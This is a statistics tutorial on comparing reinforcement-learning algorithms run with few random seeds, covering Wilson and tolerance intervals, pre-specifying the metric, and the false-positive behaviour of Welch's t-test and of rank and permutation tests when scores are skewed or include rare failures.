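The 95% Wilson interval for a success rate does not shrink to a point when every run succeeds, unlike the textbook formula p ± z√(p(1−p)/n). Algorithm A's 10 successes in 10 runs give an interval from 72% to 100%, and algorithm B's 7 in 10 give 40% to 89%. The intervals overlap, and ten runs each are too few to show that A is more reliable. If three of the twenty runs were bound to fail under either algorithm, a random split into two groups of ten would put all three in the same group 21% of the time. Narrow intervals take many more runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained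 50 seeds per method, and even 50 successes out of 50 would give an interval from 92.9% to 100%.

The share of successful runs also depends on the threshold for success. If the threshold is 70 instead of 50, A succeeds in only 3 of 10 runs, while B still succeeds in 7. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* gives a real example, in which DQN had to adapt after the reward moved to a new place. When DQN's stored experience was cleared at the time of the move, 14 of 18 runs reached a score of 0.8 at some point, but only 6 reached 0.9.

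An agent can reach a goal once without having learned to reach it. In the same study, A2C reached the goal at least once in 12 of 15 runs at a medium difficulty of DeepSea, an exploration task with a single distant goal, yet its summary success rate at the end of training was zero. Agents acting at random found the goal in 75 of 100 attempts. A success threshold based on an outside requirement, such as a robot having to complete its route, is easier to defend than a round number.

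A *tolerance interval* describes the spread of individual runs by giving a range that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a stated share β of all future runs. As runs accumulate, it approaches the range where the runs fall, whereas a confidence interval for the mean narrows towards a single value. The version that Patterson and colleagues recommend assumes no particular distribution. It starts from percentiles of the observed scores and moves them outwards to allow for the limited sample, using the binomial distribution to estimate how many of the observed runs probably lie outside the middle β of the distribution.

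*Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used such intervals to compare versions of DQN that differ in how often they learn from stored experience. The interval was much narrower with eight updates per step than with one, and its lower end was better, so more updates made the algorithm more consistent and improved its worst runs. A plot of means with confidence intervals would not have shown this directly.

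Ten runs are too few for a useful tolerance interval. The widest range they can offer without an assumption about the distribution runs from the lowest score to the highest, and the confidence that this range contains at least a share β of future runs is

1 − nβⁿ⁻¹ + (n−1)βⁿ.

With n = 10 runs, we can be only 26% confident that the range from the lowest to the highest score will contain at least β = 90% of future runs. Reaching 95% confidence takes 46 runs. With ten runs, we can say with 95% confidence only that about 60% of future runs of A will score between 60 and 73. The matching range for B is 5 to 88, which is correct but includes a wide gap where no run scored. When scores form clearly separated groups, the share of successful runs and the typical score within each group are more informative. B succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, and those runs score about 83.

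### Fixing the quantity before the runs

An advocate of A could publish the means and an advocate of B the medians, and both would be accurate. It is common for different metrics to favor different algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning* found that the apparent best algorithm depends "materially" on the metric, and Agarwal and colleagues found that well-known Atari algorithms rank differently by median than by IQM.

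Choosing the quantity after looking at the scores also invalidates the test that follows. Suppose two algorithms are identical, and a researcher tests three quantities at the 5% level and reports whichever is significant. The chance of a false positive is then between 5% and 15%, depending on how closely the three tests agree. Choosing a definition of the IQM or changing the threshold for success after seeing the scores has the same effect. Chan and colleagues gave their measures few adjustable settings to limit what psychologists call "researcher degrees of freedom".

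The remedy is to write down the score, the quantity, its exact formula and any threshold before the main runs. The choice should depend on the intended user, and earlier runs of the same algorithms can show whether failures are likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, specified six tests for one experiment before its formal runs. It also states that its corrections for multiple testing cover only the tests it lists, not every earlier choice of protocol and hypothesis.

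The significance test should also compare the quantity reported in the results table. *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) bolds the highest IQM, then uses a t-test for equal means to decide which other methods to bold. On the invented data, this procedure would bold B for its higher IQM and also A because its mean is higher, without testing whether their IQMs differ.

A researcher who chooses one quantity in advance can still report others, and with ten runs there is room to print every score. If the runs show something unexpected, such as three failures from an algorithm that had never failed before, the researcher should still report the planned comparison of medians, with the failures beside it. A claim that the other algorithm is more reliable needs to be tested on new runs of both.

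## The t-test with few seeds: how often it misleads

Suppose we had planned to compare the means in the invented data. A's ten runs average 66.5 and B's average 60.5, a gap of 6 points. The usual test for such a gap is the t-test. The original version, Student's t-test, assumes that both algorithms have the same variance, which is plainly untrue here, since the standard deviation is 4.1 for A and 36.4 for B. Welch's t-test drops that assumption but still assumes that the means behave as they would if the scores were normally distributed.

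### Welch's test on ten runs each

With sample means x̄, sample standard deviations s and n runs per algorithm, Welch's statistic is

t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

The test compares t with a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. The weight of those tails depends on a number called the degrees of freedom,

ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [(s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1)].

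Fewer degrees of freedom give the t-distribution heavier tails, so t must be further from zero to be significant. On the invented data, s_A²/n_A is 1.7 and s_B²/n_B is 132.3. The standard error is √134.0 = 11.6, so t = −6/11.6 = −0.52, with ν = 9.2 and p = 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for B's mean minus A's runs from −32 to 20. With this much spread, the means would have had to differ by more than 26 points for the difference to be significant.

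When both algorithms have the same number of runs, Student's and Welch's tests give the same t and differ only in their degrees of freedom. Student's test uses 2n − 2, here 18. Welch's ν lies between n − 1 and 2n − 2, and is close to 9 here because B contributes nearly all the uncertainty. *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust* (Derrick, Toher and White, 2016) attributes the low false positive rate of Welch's test to this adjustment of the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample variances.

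*Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017) argues that equal variances are rare in psychology and that testing the variances first is a poor way to choose between the two tests. The same reasoning applies to algorithms, since a new method often changes the spread of the scores as well as their average.

### Skewed scores make the statistic lopsided

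For normal scores, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation are independent. For skewed scores they are correlated, and this is the main way in which non-normality disturbs a t-test. Suppose that B really fails in 30% of its runs, scoring about 8 when it fails and about 83 otherwise, so its true mean is 60.5. The number of failures in a ten-run sample then determines both the sample mean and its standard error:

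| Failures in ten runs | Sample mean of B | Standard error | (Sample mean − 60.5) / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 7.5 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 60.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 12.5 | −1.2 |

One failure and five failures both put the sample mean 15 points from the truth. But the sample with one failure has a smaller spread, so its error is larger relative to its standard error. A long tail of low scores therefore produces too many large positive values of t and too few large negative ones. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) describes the opposite case, in which a long right tail skews t to the left, twice as strongly as it skews the sample mean to the right. The correlation between the sample mean and the sample standard deviation does not weaken as the sample grows.

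The size of the effect depends on the *skewness* γ, which is the average of (X − μ)³ divided by σ³. It is zero for any symmetric distribution, 2 for an exponential distribution and about −0.86 for B's ten scores. For one sample of n runs, the probability that t falls below a value x differs from the normal probability by approximately

γ (2x² + 1) φ(x) / (6√n),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At the usual two-sided threshold, x = ±1.96, this comes to 0.085 γ/√n. Each side should have a false positive rate of 2.5%. With γ = −0.86 and n = 10, the formula moves about 2.3 percentage points from one side to the other, giving about 4.8% for results that are too high and 0.2% for results that are too low. The total is still 5%, because the same quantity is added on one side and subtracted on the other.

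The imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Hesterberg calculates that, for an exponential distribution, it takes around 5,000 observations for each side to come within a tenth of its intended 2.5%. The 30 observations commonly said to be enough for a t-test are therefore far too few for skewed data if the direction of the error matters.

The direction of a false positive nearly always matters because, as Hesterberg points out, hardly anyone reports that a new method is "significantly different" without also reporting whether it is better or worse. If 4% of tests wrongly favor one algorithm and 1% wrongly favor the other, the overall error rate is the intended 5%, but the errors favor the first algorithm four times as often.

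### Why comparing two samples is safer

In a comparison of two algorithms, each sample contributes its own skewness to the difference, with opposite signs. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, work out the result for online experiments that compare two versions of a product. With n runs of each algorithm, the skewness of the difference in means is

γ_D = (γ_B σ_B³ − γ_A σ_A³) / [√n (σ_A² + σ_B²)^(3/2)],

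and γ_D takes the place of γ/√n in the formula for one sample. If the two distributions have the same skewness and the same spread, the two terms cancel and so does the imbalance, however skewed the scores are. What remains shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than 1/√n.

In *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, de Winter (2013) simulated t-tests on samples of three from a strongly skewed log-normal distribution (one where the logarithms of the values are normally distributed), with 100,000 repetitions. Testing one sample against the true mean gave 15.3% false positives. Comparing two samples from the same distribution protected the test from this inflated rate, giving only 3.4% false positives with Student's test and 2.0% with Welch's.

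The protection depends on the spreads as well as the shapes, because γ_D contains the cube of each standard deviation. If one algorithm's standard deviation is twice the other's, the cubes are in the ratio 8 to 1, so with equal skewness the smaller term cancels only an eighth of the larger. B's standard deviation is almost nine times A's, so almost nothing cancels.

Suppose all of A's scores are 6 points lower, so that the two true means are equal, and B again fails in 30% of its runs. With ten runs each, Welch's test at the 5% level gives a false positive in favor of B in about 4% of experiments, mostly those in which B never fails, and against B in about 1%, those in which B fails at least seven times. The total is again close to 5%. With five runs each, B never fails in 17% of experiments, and practically all of these give a false positive in favor of B. The false positive rate is then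 about 17%, and nearly all of the errors favor B.

Unequal numbers of runs also weaken the protection against false positives. Gong and colleagues drew 1,500 log-normal observations and split them into two groups, one five times as large as the other. Both groups came from the same distribution, but Welch's test rejected in about 5.0% of cases on one side and 1.2% on the other. A data set published with *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (2025) also reports inflated false positive rates for Welch's test when the scores are skewed and the groups differ in size.

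Even with normal scores, the t-test can produce too many false positives when the smaller group has the larger spread. In de Winter's simulation of two runs against five, with a standard deviation four times as large in the group of two, the false positive rate was 27% for Student's test and 10% for Welch's. A researcher who trains a compute-heavy new method three times and compares it with ten runs of a lighter baseline may face this problem. Using the same number of seeds for each method is a simple precaution.

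### Heavy tails mostly cost power

An extreme score is unlikely to cause a false positive, because it inflates the standard deviation as well as moving the sample mean. If n runs all score the same except for one outlier at a distance M, the outlier shifts the mean by M/n, and the standard error is also M/n. The outlier therefore contributes a t of 1 however extreme it is, which is well short of significance.

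An outlier can make a t-test miss a real difference that is obvious in a plot. Suppose only one of B's ten runs had failed and the other nine had scored about 83. B's mean would be 75.5, or 9 points above A's, and nine of its runs would beat every run of A. Yet the failure would raise the standard error to 7.7, so t would be only 1.2 and p about 0.27. Without the failed run, t would be above 9. The failure is part of how B performs, though, so this is no reason to delete the run.

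Gong and colleagues' formulas for the next-largest errors are consistent with this. At the 5% level, heavy tails lower the total rejection rate, while any uncancelled skewness raises it. When the two algorithms have similar distributions, the problem with heavy tails is therefore low power rather than false positives. When only one algorithm has a long tail, the tail also skews the comparison, which raises the false-positive rate again.

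### The same algorithm against itself

Researchers have also tested the t-test on real training runs by comparing an algorithm with itself, so that any significant difference is a false positive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known example. The researchers trained TRPO, a standard algorithm for continuous control, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the paper reports t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

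These figures are averages of t-tests along the whole training curve. No single Welch or Student test on five scores against five could give both numbers, because t = −9.09 would put the p-value below 0.001. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a test that works perfectly at the 5% level would reject for about six of them. The experiment shows convincingly that five-run averages can differ a lot by luck, but it doesn't measure how often a t-test on final scores goes wrong.

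Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a cleaner example. They compared two unnamed algorithms on HalfCheetah with five runs each, scoring every run by its mean return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. The first algorithm scored higher, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031. They then revealed that both were the same implementation of DDPG, another continuous-control algorithm. A 5% test should produce a false positive in about one of every twenty comparisons between identical algorithms, so this result alone shows the risk of relying on a single experiment, not a fault in the test.

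*How Many Random Seeds?* estimates the actual false-positive rate from 42 runs of one version of DDPG. For every N from 2 to 21, it repeatedly draws two separate groups of N runs and counts how often the test finds a difference. Welch's test rejected somewhat more than 5% of the time with small groups, including groups of five. A bootstrap test did worse, at about 10%. The paper suggests that the distribution of the scores may be responsible, because their histogram seemed to have two peaks.

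The excess for Welch's test is small, and the evidence for it is limited. If the experiment used the suggested 1,000 repetitions, each estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. All the groups also come from the same 42 runs, so an unusual feature of those runs would affect every estimate. More importantly, the experiment compares an algorithm with itself, so both groups always have the same score distribution, which is when the t-test is safest. It therefore cannot show how the test performs when one algorithm's scores vary much more than the other's.

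### Simulations with different shapes

The 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues addresses that gap with simulated scores from three distributions: a normal, a skewed log-normal, and a bimodal one made from equal parts of two normals. They gave both simulated algorithms a mean of zero so that the t-test's null hypothesis was true. They compared every pair of distributions, once with equal standard deviations and once with the second algorithm's standard deviation twice the first's. They also trained SAC and TD3, two widely used continuous-control algorithms, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, shifted the scores so that the means matched, and drew samples from them.

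The main text gives 1,000 repetitions per condition and the supplement gives 10,000. With 1,000, a true rate of 5% would usually produce an estimate between 3.6% and 6.4%, so only differences larger than that deserve attention. The results for the t-tests at a nominal level of 5% were:

| First algorithm | Second algorithm | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, equal or double spread | About 5% |
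| Log-normal | Log-normal, equal spread | About 5% |
| Log-normal | Log-normal, double spread | About 7%, even with 50 runs |
| Normal | Log-normal, double spread | About 10%, even with many runs |
| Bimodal | Any of the shapes | Above 5% with fewer than ten runs |
| SAC | TD3 | No increase reported |

Welch's test always had a slightly lower false-positive rate than Student's. Rank tests did far worse in some of the mismatched cases, and permutation tests had high false-positive rates with very few runs.

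The pattern fits the skewness formula. The skewness of two log-normal distributions cancels when their spreads are equal but only slightly when they are unequal, and a normal distribution has no skewness to offset that of a log-normal one. The formula also suggests why the last rate stays near 10%. Fewer errors on one side of the test can offset extra errors on the other only until the first side has none. After that, every further error adds to the total.

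In the supplement, Colas and colleagues raised the mean of the wider log-normal distribution by half a pooled standard deviation, and Welch's test with five runs detected the difference only 4.3% of the time. With no difference in means, the test reported one about 10% of the time. It was less likely to report a difference when one existed than when none did, because the long right tail biases it towards results that make the log-normal algorithm look worse.

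Bimodal scores can make the t-test misleading in a different way when there are very few runs. All the runs of one algorithm may land in the upper group and all the runs of the other in the lower group, so that both samples have a small spread and very different means. If the two groups are equally likely, the chance of this with n runs per algorithm is 2 × (1/2)²ⁿ, which is 12.5% with two runs each, 3.1% with three and 0.2% with five. Not every such split gives a statistically significant result.

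Colas and colleagues conclude that t-tests with fewer than five runs usually have a high false positive rate. De Winter, who studied groups of two to five, found "no fundamental objection" to the t-test even with two. They disagree less than it seems, because De Winter's skewed samples had the same distribution in both groups, which lets the skewness cancel, and none of the simulations used bimodal scores. With normal scores and equal variances, Welch's test was too cautious, with false positive rates of 2.3% for two runs each, 3.5% for three and 4.4% for five. When one standard deviation was four times the other, the false positive rate with three runs each was 5.5% for Welch's test and 8.3% for Student's.

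De Winter nevertheless prefers Student's test for very small samples because Welch's detects fewer real differences. With five normally distributed scores per group and a relative effect size of 1, Welch's test has 27% power and Student's has 29%. Protection against unequal variances seems worth that small loss. The loss is larger with two or three runs, but then either test is unlikely to detect anything except an enormous effect.

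### Does a stricter threshold solve the problem?

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a threshold below 5%, such as 1%, so that the actual false positive rate stays below 5% even when it exceeds the threshold. This is sensible in the conditions they simulated. By the skewness formula, skewness moves only 0.034 γ_D of probability from one tail to the other at the 1% level, compared with 0.085 γ_D at the 5% level, where γ_D is again the skewness of the difference in means. The DDPG false alarm, with p = 0.031, would not have been significant at the 1% level.

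The stricter 1% threshold makes real differences harder to find. With five normally distributed scores per algorithm and a relative effect size of 1, power falls from about 27% at the 5% level to roughly 10%. The test also remains lopsided. Relative to the intended false-positive rate on each side, the error from skewness is about twice as large at the 1% level as at the 5% level, although there are fewer false positives in total.

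The choice of distributions is a more serious limitation. The simulations used three shapes, one ratio of unequal spreads and one real task, and none of the three shapes had a rare failure mode. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the earlier DDPG results to testing AI coding agents, calls those results "a study-specific calibration warning, not a universal preference for one test", and the same description fits the 2019 simulations.

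Rare failures can make the t-test highly unreliable. Suppose that algorithm C scores about 83 in 95% of its runs and about 8 in the other 5%, roughly the failure rate of DQN on PuddleWorld. Its true mean is 79.25. Algorithm D never fails and scores about 79.25. The standard deviation is 2 for C's successful runs and for D's runs. The true means are equal, so every significant result is a false positive.

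With ten runs each, C has no failures in 60% of experiments. In those experiments its scores average about 83 with little spread, so Welch's test nearly always gives a significant result in C's favor. The false positive rate is about 58% at the 5% level. Using the 1% level lowers it only to about 53%, because a sample without failures gives no evidence that C can fail. At the 5% level, the rate is still about 22% with 30 runs each and about 9% with 100. Almost all of these errors favor C, the unreliable algorithm.

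If both algorithms are copies of C, the false positive rate with ten runs each is only about 2%. False positives become a problem when the two distributions differ, and reinforcement-learning papers routinely compare a new method with a baseline that fails in different ways. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* used a rank test instead of a t-test partly because of early crashes, even with 100 runs per method on most tasks. The 9% figure suggests that this concern was reasonable at that sample size, though a rank test compares how often one algorithm beats the other, not their means.

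All false positive rates calculated this way may describe a situation that hardly occurs. *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* argues that equal means with unequal variances are implausible, because groups that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Two algorithms with different failure rates, for example, will almost never have exactly the same mean.

The objection is fair, but the problem also arises when the true means differ. In the original invented example, A's true mean is 6 points higher than B's. If B fails in 30% of runs, an experiment with five runs each has about a 17% chance of declaring B significantly better, because none of its five runs fail. The chance of correctly declaring A better is about 2%. A significant result is therefore much more likely to favor B, the algorithm with the lower mean.

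Researchers still use Welch's test at these sample sizes. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a method in which a language model revises policies, comparing it with three baselines in each of ten environments, with ten runs per method. The paper uses Welch's test because the variances differed in several environments, and it applies Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds when a researcher performs many tests. With ten comparisons in a family, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5%, so the strongest findings also meet the threshold that Colas and colleagues suggest. After the correction, 28 of the 30 differences were significant. Unequal variances are a good reason to prefer Welch's test to Student's, but Welch's test does not address skewness or failures that are missing from the sample.

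A researcher who has more runs from earlier work can check the test directly. They can shift the earlier scores of the two algorithms so that their means match, then repeatedly draw n runs from each at random, apply Welch's test and count the rejections in each direction. This extends the 2018 resampling procedure to two different algorithms, and it takes seconds once the runs exist. But the pool must be large enough to include failed runs. With a 5% failure rate, 20 earlier runs have a 36% chance of including none, and the researcher would then wrongly conclude that the test is safe.

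## Rank tests and permutation tests

On the invented data, Welch's test found no sign of a difference. Other standard tests give quite different p-values for the same twenty scores:

| Test | What it responds to | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test on the means | Difference in means | 0.66 |
| Welch's t-test | Difference in means | 0.62 |
| Brunner-Munzel test | Probability of improvement | 0.22 |
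| Fisher's exact test | Share of successful runs | 0.21 |
| Mann-Whitney test | Probability of improvement | 0.14 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Any difference between the distributions | 0.012 |

The tests disagree mostly because they compare different quantities. The Mann-Whitney and Brunner-Munzel tests respond to the same quantity, but their results differ because they estimate its uncertainty differently.

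### The Mann-Whitney test

The test first ranks all twenty scores together. B's three failures take ranks 1 to 3, A's runs take ranks 4 to 13, and B's successful runs take ranks 14 to 20. B's ranks add up to 125. Subtracting 55, the lowest possible sum of ten ranks, gives U = 70, the number of the 100 A-B pairs in which B's run scores higher.

If both algorithms had the same score distribution, each of the 184,756 ways to choose B's ten ranks would be equally likely. U would then average 50, with a standard deviation of

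√(n_A n_B (N + 1)/12) = √175 = 13.2,

where N is the total number of runs. About 14% of the choices put U at least 20 away from 50, so p is about 0.14. Significance at the 5% level would take 77 wins. With two failures instead of three, B would have had 80 wins and a p-value of about 0.02.

Because the test uses only the order of the scores, taking their logarithms would not change the result.

Ties are common when scores reach a floor or a ceiling. Tied runs share the average of their ranks, so a tied pair counts as half a win. In the MountainCar experiment from *RLDiscover*, all ten ordinary DQN runs scored −200, as did two of the ten rewritten ones. The rewritten version wins 80 pairs and ties 20, so U = 90. Ties also reduce how much U can vary, so its variance becomes

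(n_A n_B/12) × [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))],

where t is the number of runs that share a score. With twelve runs at −200, the normal approximation gives p = 0.0025 without this correction and 0.0006 with it. The exact value, from counting the possible splits, is 0.0007.

With few runs there are few possible splits, which limits how small the p-value can be. The smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of splits, and it occurs when the two samples do not overlap.

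| Runs per algorithm | Possible splits | Smallest p-value | False positive rate of the exact test at the 5% level | Same for a t-test on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 5.2% |

With three runs per algorithm, the two-sided exact Mann-Whitney test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the difference, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Some software uses the normal approximation instead. Without a small adjustment called the continuity correction, this gives p = 0.0495 when all three runs of one algorithm beat all three of the other. With so few runs, it is worth checking which version the software uses.

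The last column shows the *ranked t-test*, which replaces the scores with their ranks and applies an ordinary t-test. If each algorithm has three runs and one algorithm's scores are all higher than the other's, the test compares ranks 1, 2, 3 with ranks 4, 5, 6. The means differ by 3 and the standard error is 0.82, so t = 3.67 and p = 0.02. But two of the twenty equally likely splits are this extreme, so at the 5% level the test rejects 10% of the time when the algorithms are identical. Colas and colleagues note that its statistic always increases with the Mann-Whitney statistic. The two tests therefore order the possible results identically and differ only in their p-values, so there is little reason to use the ranked t-test.

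### Equal medians do not mean equal chances

The null hypothesis of the Mann-Whitney test is that the two distributions are identical. In large samples, the test will almost certainly reject it if the probability of improvement differs from one half. The test may miss differences that leave this probability at one half, such as a difference in spread alone.

The Mann-Whitney U test compares medians only if one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. Suppose one algorithm has standard normal scores and another has log-normal scores (the exponential of a standard normal, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1). The log-normal algorithm scores higher in about 56% of pairs if their medians are equal, and in about 46% if their means are equal.

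This affects how to interpret the 2019 simulations, because Colas and colleagues aligned the medians for the rank tests and counted every rejection as a false positive. When they compared a log-normal algorithm with a normal or bimodal one, the false-positive rate was high and grew roughly linearly with the number of runs. The rate grows because more runs give the test more power to detect that one algorithm wins more than half of the pairs. Colas and colleagues instead attribute the growth to the increasing number of scores in the long tail, all of which rank above the other algorithm's scores, but the share of runs in the tail stays the same. In the 56% example, the test would reject about 10% of the time with 20 runs per algorithm, 19% with 50 and 33% with 100.

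These rejections are errors if a researcher wants to know whether the medians differ, but correct if the question is which algorithm usually wins. Colas and colleagues are right that non-normal scores alone are not a reason to switch to a rank test, but this result does not show that the test is unreliable for testing the probability of improvement.

For two bimodal distributions, one with twice the spread of the other, however, they found that the rank tests rejected the null hypothesis more than 10% of the time at every sample size they describe. If both distributions are symmetric around the same centre, each algorithm wins half of the pairs, so the tests have no difference in the probability of improvement to detect. The error comes from the formula for the variance of U, which is correct only for identical distributions.

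This error is limited when A and B have the same number of runs, n. Suppose we randomly pair each run of A with a different run of B. If the probability of improvement is p, the share of pairs that B wins has variance p(1 − p)/n. The Mann-Whitney estimate is the average of this share over all possible pairings, so its variance cannot be larger. At p = ½ the limit is 1/(4n), while the test uses about 1/(6n). The true standard deviation is therefore at most about 1.22 times the one the test uses, which can raise a 5% false positive rate to about 11% in large samples.

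The bimodal comparison comes close to this limit. Doubling the spread moves the two peaks outward, so nearly all of the narrower algorithm's runs fall between them. If A's runs always fell between B's failures and successes, and B failed half the time, the test with ten runs each would reject whenever B had at most two successes or at least eight, which happens 10.9% of the time. A rejection rate that rises well past 11% with equal numbers of runs must reflect a real difference in how often each algorithm outscores the other.

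### The Brunner-Munzel test

Brunner and Munzel's "The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem" (*Biometrical Journal*, 2000) modifies the Mann-Whitney test roughly as Welch modified Student's t-test to allow unequal variances. The null hypothesis is that the probability of improvement is one half, whatever the shapes and spreads of the score distributions, and the test estimates the variance from the data.

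For each run of A, we calculate the share of B's runs that it beats, with ties counted as half. The sample variance of these shares is v_A. Doing the same for each run of B gives v_B. With p̂ as the estimated probability of improvement, the statistic is

T = (p̂ − ½) / √(v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B).

The original version compares T with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom come from Welch's formula, with v_A and v_B in place of the score variances.

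On the invented data, every run of A beats exactly three of B's ten runs, so v_A is zero. Seven of B's runs beat all of A's runs and the other three beat none, so v_B is 0.233. T is then 0.20/0.153 = 1.31, with 9 degrees of freedom and p = 0.22. The estimate of 0.70 is B's success rate, and it is no more certain than a proportion based on ten runs. The Mann-Whitney test gives a lower p-value because it assumes a standard deviation of 0.132 instead of 0.153.

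Nowak, Pauly and Brunner (2022), in *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples*, simulated both tests 100,000 times per setting. In the following results, the scores are normal with equal means, and one algorithm has three times the standard deviation of the other:

| Runs of the steadier algorithm | Runs of the more variable one | Mann-Whitney | Brunner-Munzel |
|---|---|---|---|
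| 10 | 10 | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 15 | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 30 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 75 | 15 | 14.6% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 75 | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Like the t-test, the Mann-Whitney test performs worst when the more variable algorithm has few runs. The Brunner-Munzel figures use degrees of freedom calculated as if each group had two fewer runs, which gave better results than the original formula. Nowak and colleagues slightly prefer Perme and Manevski's variance estimate, but the differences are small.

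Their smallest groups had seven runs. With fewer, the two samples may not overlap, in which case v_A and v_B are both zero and the Brunner-Munzel statistic T is undefined. Even for identical algorithms, this happens in 10% of experiments with three runs each and 0.8% with five. Neubert and Brunner's "A studentized permutation test for the non-parametric Behrens-Fisher problem" describes a permutation version of the test, which gets its p-value from reshuffled labels instead of the t-distribution. In the simulations by Nowak and colleagues, a version of this permutation test with ten runs each rejected 5.1% of the time when the spreads were equal and 5.8% when one was three times the other.

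The Brunner-Munzel test seems the better default for comparing the probability of improvement with about seven or more runs. *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* (2026) cites an article by Karch that argues for the same default in psychology. The test does not test for a difference between medians, since the probability of improvement can differ from one half even when the medians are equal.

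### Where ranks gain and lose power

When both algorithms have long-tailed scores of the same shape, a rank test can detect a difference with far fewer runs than a t-test. An extreme score inflates the standard deviation in a t-test, but in a rank test it counts only as the highest or lowest rank. Colas and colleagues shifted one of two identical log-normal distributions by half a standard deviation. With 30 runs each, the Mann-Whitney test detected the shift in 80% of experiments and Welch's test in 54%. With 50 runs, Welch's test still detected it in only 72%. The comparison is fair because the shift moves the mean and the median equally and also changes the probability of improvement.

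For normal scores with the same relative effect size and number of runs, Mann-Whitney had 46% power and Welch 48%, so using ranks lost very little power. Ranks did much worse for two bimodal distributions with unequal spreads, where Mann-Whitney had 55% power and Welch 94%, even with 100 runs each. When most of one algorithm's runs lie between the two peaks of the other, moving the peaks a little changes the mean but hardly changes which run scores higher in each pair.

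Colas and colleagues compared SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah using real training runs. They write that tests on means need 10 to 15 runs for 80% power and tests on medians need 15 to 20, but the table behind this statement appears to have mislabeled columns. The Mann-Whitney column shows 11% power with two runs per algorithm, which is impossible because the smallest possible p-value is 0.33. The column headed "t-test" has zeros for two and three runs, as the Mann-Whitney column should, and the column headed "Welch" fits the ranked t-test.

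The headings of these four columns were almost certainly swapped. The permutation test supports this because it compares means, as the t-tests do, yet its power of 67% with ten runs is close to the 64% and 66% listed for the rank tests and well below the 77% and 79% listed for the t-tests. If we swap the headings back, Mann-Whitney had 77% power with ten runs and Welch had 64%, and the rank tests, not the t-tests, needed only 10 to 15 runs. The rank tests were therefore more powerful on the one real task in the study.

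### Permutation tests

A permutation test can use any statistic, and the Mann-Whitney test is a permutation test on ranks. For a difference in means, the two-sided p-value is the share of all possible splits of the pooled scores into two groups of the original sizes, including the observed split, that give an absolute difference at least as large as the observed one.

The observed gap on the invented data is 6 points. All three failures fall in the same group in 21% of the splits, and the gap in those splits is always at least 6. Many other splits also have gaps this large, so p is about 0.66.

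When two algorithms have identical score distributions, every split of the pooled scores between them is equally likely. The false positive rate of a test at the 5% level therefore cannot exceed 5%, whatever the sample size or the shape of the distribution. Statisticians call such a test *exact*. Mathieu and colleagues note that the finite-sample guarantee of AdaStop, their sequential permutation test, also applies only when the score distributions are equal, not when only their means are.

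If only the means are equal, the argument no longer holds. Reshuffling mixes the two spreads, so the variance of the gap across splits is approximately

σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A,

whereas the true variance is σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B. Suppose A has a standard deviation of 10 and 20 runs, and B has a standard deviation of 40 and 5 runs. The true standard deviation of the gap is 18, but the splits suggest about 10. In large samples with these proportions, the test would reject about 28% of the time.

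Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn that a permutation test on the raw gap between mean scores can give a significant result in favour of the algorithm whose true mean is lower. The remedy is to *studentise* the gap by dividing it by its estimated standard error in every split of the scores. This gives Welch's t, and they credit the result to Janssen. The studentised test is exact when the two score distributions are identical, and its false positive rate approaches the intended rate in large samples whenever the means are equal. *Randomization Inference* (2024) reports a simulation with samples of 100 earnings records, in which the studentised test rejected at about the intended rate for every share of men tried.

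With equal numbers of runs, studentising makes no difference to a two-sided permutation test on means. The total spread of the pooled scores is fixed, so a split with a larger gap between the group means has less spread within the groups. Ranking the splits by the absolute value of the gap or of t therefore gives the same order and the same p-value. The two variance formulas also agree when n_A = n_B. A researcher who trains every algorithm on the same number of seeds can use the unstudentised test.

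A permutation test on medians can reject too often when the two distributions differ in spread, even if the groups are the same size. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests at the 5% level on two normal distributions with equal medians but different spreads. With 101 observations in each group, the simple test rejected 23% of the time and the studentised version rejected 6% of the time. With groups of 13 and 21, even the studentised version rejected 15% of the time. A permutation test on medians is therefore a poor choice for small samples if the spreads may differ.

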